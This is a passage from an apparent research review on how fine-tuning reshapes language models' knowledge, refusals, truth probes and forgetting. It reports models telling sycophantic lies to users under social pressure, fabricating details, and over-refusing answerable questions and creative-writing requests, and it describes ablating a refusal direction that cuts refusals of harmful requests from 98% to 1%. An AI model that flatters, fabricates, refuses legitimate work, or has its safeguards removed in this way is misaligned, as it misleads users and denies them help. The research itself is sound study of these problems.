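Calderon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without looking inside any model. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using the behavioural definitions of encoded and known facts described earlier. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Thinking, or writing out intermediate text before answering, let the models recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The questions needed no chain of reasoning, so thinking probably helped the models find facts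 they had stored. However, the same pattern could arise if models sometimes worked out the answer from related facts, since a model that lacks one fact may lack the related ones too.

The recall failures were most common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those. For the least visited pages, it encoded 94.5% of the facts and directly recalled 63.3% of those. Questions that reversed the order of the source text were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models had apparently stored the link between the two names in both directions.

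The definitions make the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because a model needs to pass only one test on a fact for it to count as encoded, but four for it to count as known. The encoding tests also include about a hundred words of the original article, which may help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. The tests measure only behaviour, so they don't locate any fact in the weights.

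Calderon and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge found by probes may be facts that a model can produce in some contexts but not in others. Whether or not this is right, today's assistants still fail to use much of what they learned in pretraining.

### From a familiar name to a refusal

Recalling a fact is only half of the problem, because an assistant also has to notice when there is nothing to recall. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the origin of this ability in Gemma 2. A transformer processes text in a few dozen layers, and after each layer it holds a vector of activations for every token. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which approximate such a vector *x* as a sum of a few "features",

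*x* ≈ *b* + Σ_*j* *a*_*j* *d*_*j*,

where *b* is a constant, *d*_*j* is the fixed direction of feature *j* and *a*_*j* is how active the feature is.

They asked the base model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that were active on one group and not the other, for all four kinds of name. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

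Ferrando and colleagues then tested these features in the chat model, which Google had trained to decline some questions. They asked it about unknown names while adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations. Adding the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma decline almost every question, and it also declined to discuss a famous basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the weights so that no layer could write in the "unknown" feature's direction. Adding the "known" feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1.

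The autoencoders had been trained only on the base model, so the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names must have existed before the model learned to refuse. Fine-tuning seems to have connected this distinction to a new response, much as Kang and colleagues inferred from behaviour alone. In the base model, the "unknown" direction already reduced the activity of components that retrieve facts about a name. One reason for caution is that the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, far beyond anything in normal use. The experiment that removed the direction doesn't have this problem.

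Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They built a partial copy of the model, replacing some of its neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They traced how these features influence one another on a prompt, then suppressed some of them in the real model to check the result. Haiku declines to answer by default, and "known entity" features switch this default off, according to a summary in *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*.

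This arrangement suggests how some fabrications arise. A familiar name can turn off the default refusal even if the model knows little about the person. Michael Jordan's name turns it off, and the model answers correctly. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* contrasts this with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to turn off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact the user wants.

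Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are ones where it worked. They also studied only the finished assistant, so their work shows a mechanism that can exist after post-training. The evidence that such a mechanism starts in the base model comes from studies of Gemma and Llama.

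### Which internal directions survive

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned models more broadly, mainly Llama 3.1 and Mistral. To find where a model uses a fact, they took a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one with Seattle in place of Paris. They ran the model on the false statement, replaced one activation vector with its counterpart from the true one, and checked whether the answer moved towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the replacement affects the answer. For Llama, the maps of the base and tuned models correlated at about 0.98 or higher.

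Activations moved from the base model into the tuned model nearly always worked, but those moved the other way often failed. So post-training kept the base model's representation of these facts and added something the base model couldn't use.

They then looked for a truth direction, the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. On six sets of statements, a probe built from the base model classified the tuned Llama's activations with 81–99% accuracy, always within four percentage points of a probe built from the tuned model. Adding the base model's truth direction also changed the tuned model's answers about as effectively as adding the tuned model's own.

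By contrast, post-training appears to have built a largely new mechanism for refusing harmful requests. The tuned Llama refused 98% of such requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction left it at 95%. This doesn't contradict the Gemma experiments, which were about declining for lack of knowledge.

Du and colleagues could not explain why tuned models are overconfident. They examined "entropy neurons", which make a model more or less sure of its next token without changing which token is most likely. The base and tuned models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so the overconfidence must have another cause.

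The statements in these tests were short and simple, and truth was the only consideration. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried harder cases in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They built probes for five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and tested them on sycophantic lies. To collect these lies, they asked a model a science question, then asked it again after a user claiming to have a PhD endorsed a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie.

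In the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, probes trained on one kind of truth worked well on the other kinds, but were barely better than guessing on the sycophantic lies, with AUROC scores of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, so there was a direction common to all these cases, although training on the narrower sets had not found it.

Post-training widened the separation. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 in the tuned version of the larger model and 0.59 in the tuned version of the smaller. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why assistants flatter users more than base models do. They haven't shown that the change in geometry causes the flattery, and 0.74 was not a strong score. Still, the result limits how far the findings of Du and colleagues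 extend, because post-training can preserve the truth direction for statements about cities while changing how that direction relates to an answer given under social pressure.

### When the answer and the activations disagree

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) measured both what six base models and their tuned versions represent and what they answer. The first task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper passages and 238 textbook summaries. The correct answer is always known, and the text contains everything needed to find it, so a missing fact can't explain a wrong answer.

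For each text, Laubrock compared the log-probabilities of the answers "AI" and "human". Sensitivity is

*d*′ = √2 · *z*(AUROC),

where AUROC is the chance that an AI text gets a stronger preference for "AI" than a human text does, and *z* converts this chance into standard deviations of a bell curve. A *d*′ of 0 is guessing, 1 means that the model orders 76% of pairs correctly, and −1 means that it orders only 24% correctly. A general tendency to answer "human" doesn't affect *d*′, because it shifts the preference for every text equally. A negative value means that signs of AI writing push the model towards "human".

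Probes did well, with median values of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspapers and 3.70 for the textbooks. Values for the models' answers were often near or below 0, and post-training lowered them in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). This average was fairly stable when Laubrock reworded the prompt, but individual results were not, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three wordings.

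Where developers had published intermediate versions, most of the decline came from supervised fine-tuning. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt often improved the answers of both base and tuned models, but the tuned models still did worse. On the chats, most tuned models treated long words and a formal style as signs of AI, which may once have been a fair stereotype. The AI messages in this set, however, came from recent models told to sound like friends in a group chat.

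Post-training also changed how models used background information. If a prompt raises the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, the log-odds of "AI" should rise by ln 16, or 2.77 nats. The base models moved by 6–51% of this amount. Five of the six tuned models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times this amount, and the sixth hardly changed. Part of the larger shift is a general increase in confidence, since the tuned models also gave more extreme log-odds to the texts themselves.

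The second task used public data and gave the opposite result. Models had to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India. The table compares answers on this task with those on the textbook summaries.

| Model | Authorship of textbook summaries, base → tuned | Truth of negated statements, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.01 → −0.49 | 0.06 → 3.46 |
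| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 1.64 → 0.68 | 1.97 → 4.54 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.55 → −0.02 | 4.54 → 4.54 |
| Olmo 2, 7 billion | −0.12 → −0.44 | 0.80 → 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | 0.43 → −0.04 | −0.88 → 4.54 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.01 → 0.39 | 4.54 → 3.80 |

The highest possible score for the negated statements was 4.54, and probes reached it in every base model. Four of the six base models nevertheless answered poorly, and post-training fixed this in all four. (The Gemma base models and the tuned Olmo 3 on the textbooks gave little probability to either permitted answer, so their scores are less reliable.) On a third set, ordinary statements about varied facts, the base models' answers mostly scored close to the probes, and post-training changed them much less. Post-training helped most where a model's answers did not fully reflect information it already had.

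### What a probe does not prove

Laubrock's comparisons also show how easily a probe's results can be misread. A simple word-counting classifier that used no language model scored 1.73 on the chats, better than the typical probe. A probe on the average of the token vectors, before the network had processed them, scored 1.48. A successful authorship probe therefore shows that the activations preserve the style of the text, but not that the model has formed any view about who wrote it.

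A probe can also learn something that coincides with its label. Laubrock trained one on simple statements about cities and tested it on negated ones. In the base versions of Olmo 2 and Apertus, it got them backwards, with scores of −1.28 and −1.43. The probe had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe got the direction right, scoring 0.69 and 3.05. Probes for authorship had a similar problem in Gemma and Qwen, where one trained on newspapers put the chats in the wrong order.

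Failure to find a direction is just as hard to interpret, because a different training set may reveal one that the first did not, as happened with the sycophantic lies.

A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, so Ying and colleagues tested this by pushing activations along their truth directions. Directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but the direction common to all kinds made it slightly worse. This test can also mislead, because pushing activations may change the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Swapping activations or layers between two versions of a model doesn't require constructing a direction, but it also has problems.

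### Stitching and patching

Laubrock used two such exchanges. The first, model stitching, locates a change in the depth of the network:

1. Take the base model and its fine-tuned version, which have the same structure and started from the same weights.
2. Run a prompt through the first few layers of one model.
3. Pass the resulting activations to the remaining layers of the other, and record the answer.
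4. Repeat with the join at different depths.

On the negated statements, an Apertus hybrid with its first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned model answered as well as the fine-tuned model. With the first 16 layers from the base model, it did as badly as the base model. The weights responsible for the improvement were therefore mainly in layers 9 to 16 of 32. The decline on authorship depended on even earlier layers.

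The second exchange, activation patching, locates the change within the prompt:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save its activations after a chosen layer.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt up to that layer.
3. Replace its activations at some of the tokens, for example those of the statement or those after it, with the saved ones.
4. Let the base model finish, and measure how much of the difference between the two models the replacement transferred.

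Halfway through Apertus's layers, replacing the activations after the statement completely repaired the base model's answers, from −0.87 to 4.15. Replacing those of the statement itself had no effect. The model gathers the information for its answer at the tokens after the statement, so this looks like a change in readout. The authorship results were similar at that depth, where activations from the text made no difference and those after it transferred the decline.

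The separation did not hold in the lower layers. In Olmo 2, the fine-tuned activations for the negated statement alone transferred 82% of the repair at layer 12. The repair also transferred when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning had changed how Olmo 2 encodes a negated statement, whatever the task. The statement's activations transferred at most 45% of the repair in the larger Gemma, 23% in Apertus and 19% in the smaller Gemma. For authorship, the text's own activations carried part of the decline in the lower layers of Apertus but none of it in Olmo 2.

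Post-training can therefore change more than the readout. The upper layers of Olmo 2's base model could already use a properly encoded negation, and fine-tuning provided that encoding. Laubrock considers the results partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, since most of the information was there before post-training, but the changes reached well below the final layers.

The hybrid results also need some caution, because stitching can apparently create effects that neither model has. On the textbook summaries, Apertus scored 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after it, but a hybrid with 8 fine-tuned layers at the bottom scored −0.50, worse than either.

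*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found the largest changes elsewhere, in the activations and weights of the final layers. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. When the researchers fine-tuned only the middle layers of Olmo 2, the model solved 37.5% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 28% when they used the same method on every layer. This result fits Laubrock's better than the size measurements do.

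### Two thousand labels

Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data for Olmo 2 to find out why post-training had repaired one judgment and damaged another. The data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, and none to judge whether an AI had written a text. The data for Apertus showed the same contrast. This suggests that models improve at the judgments they are trained to make, but they could have learned to handle negation from many other things in the data.

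To test the idea directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the Olmo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 extra judgments. Most of the extra judgments were about whether a person or an AI had written a German news article. They came in three versions that differed only in their labels, which were correct in the first, marked the more formal articles as AI in the second, and were random in the third. In a further control, the model judged each article's topic instead. The table gives the average *d*′ of the answers over three training runs.

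| Test texts | No extra judgments | Correct labels | "Formal means AI" | Random labels | Topic judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other news articles | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper passages | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on two thousand correct labels made the model good at judging news and fairly good at judging textbooks written by a different AI. On the chats, the same training made it worse than guessing. Probes could still distinguish the chats' writers almost as well as before (1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model), so the model had not lost this information.

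Laubrock's explanation is that the labels taught the model to use a signal for AI-written news that the base model already had, and that this signal is reversed for chats. A probe trained on the base model to detect news authorship supports this. Its scores for individual chats had a correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the model trained on random labels. Classifiers that counted words or letter sequences in the news predicted the answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43.

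It is encouraging for truth-tracking that a small training set was enough to connect a model's answers to information it had not been using. It is worrying that the model still learned a rule that failed on another kind of text, even though every label was correct. If Laubrock had tested the model only on news and textbooks, the rule would have looked like a general ability to recognise AI writing.

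The experiment tested only one model and used LoRA rather than full fine-tuning. It also did not reproduce the decline in Olmo 2's official version, whose developers used about 940,000 conversations and trained all the weights. It is still unknown which of those conversations taught the model to misjudge authorship.

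## 2025–2026: Why learning new facts damages old ones

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts made it give wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. One possible explanation was Schulman's argument that training a model on answers it can't look up teaches it to guess. Later experiments suggest that much of the damage has another cause. Training a model on a new fact also changes how it responds to similar names, and it can lose the answers it used to give for them.

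### Three explanations

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared three accounts of the damage.

| Account | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Training rewards an answer to every question, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows | Similar damage from all unfamiliar facts, whatever the names in them look like |
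| Capacity | The weights have limited room, and new facts displace old ones | Damage that grows with the number of new facts and affects old facts of every kind |
| Interference | Learning about one name changes the model's response to similar names | Damage mainly to old facts that resemble the new ones |

More than one of these could be true. To find out which mattered most, Kaplan and colleagues first repeated the 2024 experiment with smaller open models, chiefly a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They sorted questions with SLiCK and trained the model on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. They tested it on highly known facts they had kept out of the training set.

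The model learned the format of the task in the first epoch or two and got 93% of the test questions right. Its accuracy then fell to 78% as it memorised the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. Training only on the known facts left accuracy at about 96%, so fine-tuning itself did little harm. Two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling to about 85% when the training set included unknown facts.

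Accuracy fell more on maybe-known facts, which the model knew less securely, from about 64% to 43%. Training on the mixture barely changed accuracy on weakly known facts, which the model never gave as its first choice in the sorting test. Accuracy on these stayed at about 14%, but training only on highly known facts cut it to 4 or 5%. Training only on very familiar facts may therefore protect what a model knows well but make its weaker knowledge harder to recall.

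### Invented cities and random identifiers

To distinguish between the three accounts, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country at random. In one version, they made the names by recombining pieces of real ones, so that Bergamo and Pasadena became "Bergadena". In the other, they gave each place a random identifier such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both versions used the same question format and training method. They trained the model on between a thousand and a million new facts in each version, and it learned all of them every time.

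At a million facts, the place-like names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the random identifiers reduced it by 0–4 points at every size. A shortage of capacity can't explain this difference, because both versions had the same number of facts to store. Even a million of these facts is not much information, since choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits. The answers total less than 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion parameters.

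The researchers then made two intermediate versions of each place-like name by replacing one or two of its pieces with pieces of random identifiers. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely the base model's activations for each kind of name resembled its activations for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Names of the 10,000 new places | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on real places |
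|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Place-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Place-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Place-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more the new names resembled real cities, the more the model forgot. This resemblance was measured in the base model, so fine-tuning can't have created it. The answers mattered much less. With a million place-like names, the model lost 38–41 points whether the new "countries" were real, invented or random labels, and with identifiers it lost 4 points in all three cases.

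Kaplan and colleagues describe the overlap as semantic, but Bergadena resembles real city names in spelling as well as apparent meaning. Dang and colleagues separated the two by training a model on reasoning questions about invented people, such as whether someone's birth year was odd, then testing it on people it knew. Accuracy fell by 25.6% on questions of the same form, by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning (such as whether the year was even), and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording. So the damage may spread mainly between inputs that share tokens.

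Kaplan and colleagues also think guessing alone cannot easily explain their result, because the place-like names and the identifiers were equally unfamiliar. This argument is not conclusive, because random identifiers look unlike anything else a model has trained on, so it could learn to guess about them without guessing about anything else.

### How one fact can overwrite another

To explain why similarity should matter, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's knowledge as an associative memory, a matrix that turns a subject into an answer. Each subject *x* has a key *k*_*x*, the vector of activations that the model forms when it reads the name. Each answer *y* has an output vector *u*_*y*. The memory is the sum

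*W* = Σ_*x* *u*_answer(*x*) *k*_*x*ᵀ,

and the score of answer *y* for subject *x* is *u*_*y*ᵀ*W* *k*_*x*. The model gives the answer with the highest score.

1. Before fine-tuning, "Italy" has the highest score for Milan.
2. The model trains on the statement that Bergadena is in Greece. This adds η(*u*_Greece − *ū*) *k*_Bergadenaᵀ to the memory, where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average output vector under the model's current prediction.
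3. Someone asks about Milan. The addition has changed the score of each answer *y* by

η⟨*u*_*y*, *u*_Greece − *ū*⟩ · ⟨*k*_Bergadena, *k*_Milan⟩.

The first term depends only on the answers and raises the score of "Greece". The second is the overlap between the two subjects' keys, and it determines how much of that increase carries over to Milan. If the keys were at right angles, learning about Bergadena would not change the scores for Milan. Because they overlap, the score of "Greece" for Milan moves closer to that of "Italy", and after enough such updates another country may score higher than "Italy".

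With many new facts, the pushes go in different directions and partly cancel. In the model, the size of the remaining disturbance depends on *S*, the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones. Forgetting is more likely if *S* or the learning rate is large, and less likely if the correct answer started with a big lead.

Kaplan and colleagues intend this only as a guide to which conditions cause more forgetting, but with the similarities they measured, it puts two conditions in the wrong order. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an *S* of at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000. Ten thousand place-like names give at most 10,000, even if every one had the same key as the old city. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting. They caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the place-like names, so most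 of the measured similarity between an identifier and a city must be harmless.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. In its version of the memory, every key has a part common to all subjects and a part specific to one. The common part passes on only the average push from all the new facts, which is small when the new answers are spread across the same range as the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues had balanced their countries in this way. Much of the 0.45 may come from the common part, and that share would then cause little interference.

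### Facts that survive out of reach

The common part does matter when the new answers are all of one kind. Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, with each group's hometowns, employers and other details drawn from its own list. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose details came from the second group's list. The model's recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined, although the fine-tuning data included no one from that group.

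They trace the collapse to a shift that all the old facts share. Early in fine-tuning, the model's activations for every person move in the same direction, which favours answers from the second list but preserves the differences between people in the first group. Because layer normalisation fixes the length of each vector, a large shift shrinks those differences, including for the new people. Training therefore reverses the shift once the model has learned enough about the new people individually. When the researchers subtracted the shared part of the change in the answer scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

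They found something similar in the one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 base model. Fine-tuning on invented people with random employers and countries reduced its recall of real facts, though recall later partly recovered. When the model was fine-tuned on real products whose makers it didn't know, recall fell and did not recover. They suggest that the kind of product gives a clue to the kind of maker, so the shared shift keeps helping with the new answers and training never reverses it.

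In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Olmo 2 had therefore kept most of the facts it seemed to have forgotten. These results come from one small model, and the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 20 invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating the same statement in two formats, the model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. Using varied examples to teach the later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 points, while changing how they had taught the earlier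 fact itself made no clear difference.

For facts on which the model now failed every question, 69% of its answers contained something from a fact it had learned later, which looks more like interference than blind guessing. The model still assigned the forgotten statements a much higher probability than it had before learning them, keeping a median of 69% of the original gain in log-probability. However, O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the answers could be recovered. The repeated statements changed the weights more than the varied examples did, which may account for some of the difference in retention.

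*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes the same sequence in models trained on an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning soon stopped the models from using some of the old rules in their own output, but took much longer to remove their ability to use those rules to predict how a given text could continue. In terms of the earlier distinction between encoding and recall, fine-tuning seems to damage recall first.

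### When the model stops looking at the name

Dang and colleagues looked for the cause of forgetting in attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens when writing the next one. They measured how much attention their models gave to a person's name when starting an answer. Training on facts about unknown people reduced this attention, and accuracy fell too. When the researchers penalised changes to the output of the attention layers, the model forgot much less. But the penalty also reduced the accuracy of a model trained only on known facts by about 4%.

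This evidence fits the guessing account better than Kaplan and colleagues' evidence does. If every training question about universities concerns an unfamiliar person, the name doesn't help the model predict the answer until it has memorised the answers. Until then, the model does just as well by ignoring the name and choosing a likely university. It may then also ignore the names of people whose universities it could previously recall. Including known facts, which the model can already recall, would make names useful again. This could be why Dang and colleagues saw much less damage when each kind of fact included some known examples. Half of the facts in Kaplan and colleagues' main training set were known, so training was less likely to make their model ignore names. The two groups may have been studying different causes of the same damage.

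Dang and colleagues reduced the damage by putting known facts at the end of training. They took a training set of only unknown facts and made the last 20% of the examples known ones. Accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on real-world questions was slightly better. Mixing the same examples in random order worked less well. The method also helped with kinds of fact that were missing from the final 20%, so it did more than refresh particular answers.

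### Learning without forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues tested two other repairs. The simpler one keeps the model from learning the new facts at all. Transformers alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge. The researchers froze one type of layer and trained the other. The table also includes their second repair, self-distillation.

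| Training | Unknown training facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, known facts only | None in the training set | 95.8% |

When only its attention layers were trained, the model answered 95% of the known training questions correctly but learned almost none of the unknown facts. It could therefore learn the task without learning new facts, as one would expect if post-training brings out knowledge the model already has. In the two larger models, however, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, and the researchers had to train only one type of attention matrix to prevent it.

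Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while keeping its other predictions steady:

1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the format.
2. Save a frozen copy, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on the known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions.

The loss is

*L* = *L*_task + λ · τ² · mean_*j* KL(softmax(*t*_*j*/τ) ‖ softmax(*s*_*j*/τ)).

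*L*_task is the ordinary loss on the training answers. At each token position *j*, *t*_*j* and *s*_*j* are the scores that the teacher and the model in training give to every possible token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The weight λ was 1, and τ, which controls how much the comparison concentrates on the most likely tokens, was 0.5.

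With self-distillation, forgetting fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts. Methods that limit changes to the weights instead, including LoRA, left accuracy on the old facts at 80–83%. In the memory model, interference changes the scores of competing answers. Self-distillation may work better because it penalises those changes directly, while a limit on the weights restricts harmful and harmless changes alike. In a test with the place-like names, matching the teacher on its 76 most likely tokens at each position was enough to reduce forgetting, but matching it on 76 random tokens was not.

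These training sets contained isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also tried the repairs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the instruction dataset that LIMA had been compared with. A language model compared the trained models' answers with Alpaca's reference answers, and a tie counted as half a win.

| Training on Alpaca | Answers preferred to the reference | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
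| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| All weights | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Both repairs left the model more accurate than before, and self-distillation did so without any apparent loss of answer quality. But the factual test had only 229 questions. After ordinary training, the model scored 17 questions below the best score in any run and only about six below the base model, so the problem may be fairly small in realistic training.

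### Guessing is a different error

Kaplan and colleagues measured the damage only on facts that the model had shown at least some knowledge of before training. A model that places Milan in Greece after fine-tuning, for example, has lost access to a fact it knew. Schulman's argument was about guessing, as when a model invents the maker of a product it never read about. Kaplan and colleagues' results explain much of the damage found in 2024, but they don't show whether the same training also makes a model more likely to guess when it has no answer.

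Preventing forgetting may not stop a model from guessing. In self-distillation, the teacher has just been trained for an epoch to answer every question directly, so a model that stays close to it may keep answering questions it should decline. The earlier experiments that relabelled unfamiliar training questions "I don't know" remain a better test of Schulman's argument, because they measured how models responded to other unfamiliar questions.

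Becker and colleagues also come closer to testing it, since they asked their models for biographies of 500 people, many of whom the models knew little about. Their most cautious method, Recall Rewrite, removed claims from the training answers if the base model could not recall them. For each factual claim, a stronger model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. The claim counted as known if at least two questions got an answer that supported it and no more than two got one that contradicted it. The method also reduced fabrication outside biographies. On WildHalu, a test covering 500 people, places and other subjects, the share of correct claims rose from 77% to 84%, with 55 refusals.

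To check that the unknown claims were responsible, Becker and colleagues varied how many of the factual claims in the training answers were known. They kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training set the same.

| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

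All three models saw 302 refusals in training, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often, as Schulman's argument would predict. A few hundred refusals seem to do little to offset training answers that go beyond what the model knows. However, cutting unknown claims from all to half of the claims in the training answers hardly changed the share of claims the model got right, so the effect was not gradual. Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on only one base model, and the training answers with no known claims were also somewhat shorter.

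Later stages of post-training can also reduce fabrication. In the released versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, 31% of the claims in biographies were correct after supervised fine-tuning, 46% after preference training and 52% after reinforcement learning. Refusals rose from 9 to 229 over the same stages, so the model improved partly by refusing to answer more often.

Rewriting the 3,468 training answers cost $43.98, or a little over a cent each. At that rate, rewriting the 2.27 million example answers used for Olmo 3 would cost about $29,000, not counting the computation for the base model's own replies. Longer answers would cost more. The loss of useful answers may matter more than the money. On WildHalu, the number of correct claims fell from 8,059 to 6,157. Another test includes unanswerable questions that mention things that don't exist. The model refused 79% of these, compared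 with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning, but 37% of its refusals were to questions that did have answers, up from 32%. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing.

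## 2026: Measuring how much information post-training adds

LIMA's thousand training examples were enough to make people like a model's answers, but people's preferences are a poor guide to whether answers are correct. From 2024, researchers varied the size of the training set and checked the model's answers against an answer key. By 2026, some were trying to measure, in bits, how much information the training had added.

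### More examples, more right answers

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on sets of different sizes. Scores rose with the number of examples *D* along a curve of the form

*P* = *a* · *D*^(1/*b*),

where *P* is the score and *a* and *b* are constants for each model and task. The table shows how much the fitted curves rise for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.

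| Task | Examples in the full set | Relative rise in score with ten times the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 7,500 | 35% |
| Questions that combine two facts | 2,700 | 34% |
| Following detailed instructions | 5,000 | 21% |
| Same test, less suitable examples | 15,000 | 12% |
| Programming | 10,000 | 10% |

On maths, the fitted curve gives this model about 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with all 7,500. The curve describes only the tested range, since it would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. A better base model helped more than extra data. By the fitted curves, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reaches 69% with 1,000 examples, more than the smaller model does with 7,500.

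The LIMA experiments found no visible benefit from 16 times as many examples, but they used ChatGPT's grades rather than an answer key. In the maths comparison by Raghavendra and colleagues, these two kinds of grading favoured different models. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84% of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.2% of the time, but the LIMA-trained model solved only 14.7% of the problems, while the maths-trained model solved 46.5%.

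To find out what the extra examples had taught, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the models' wrong answers. The training answers broke each problem into smaller questions and gave the result in a fixed format. Formatting errors fell quickly over the first 100 examples and little after that, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis describes style fairly well but not reasoning.

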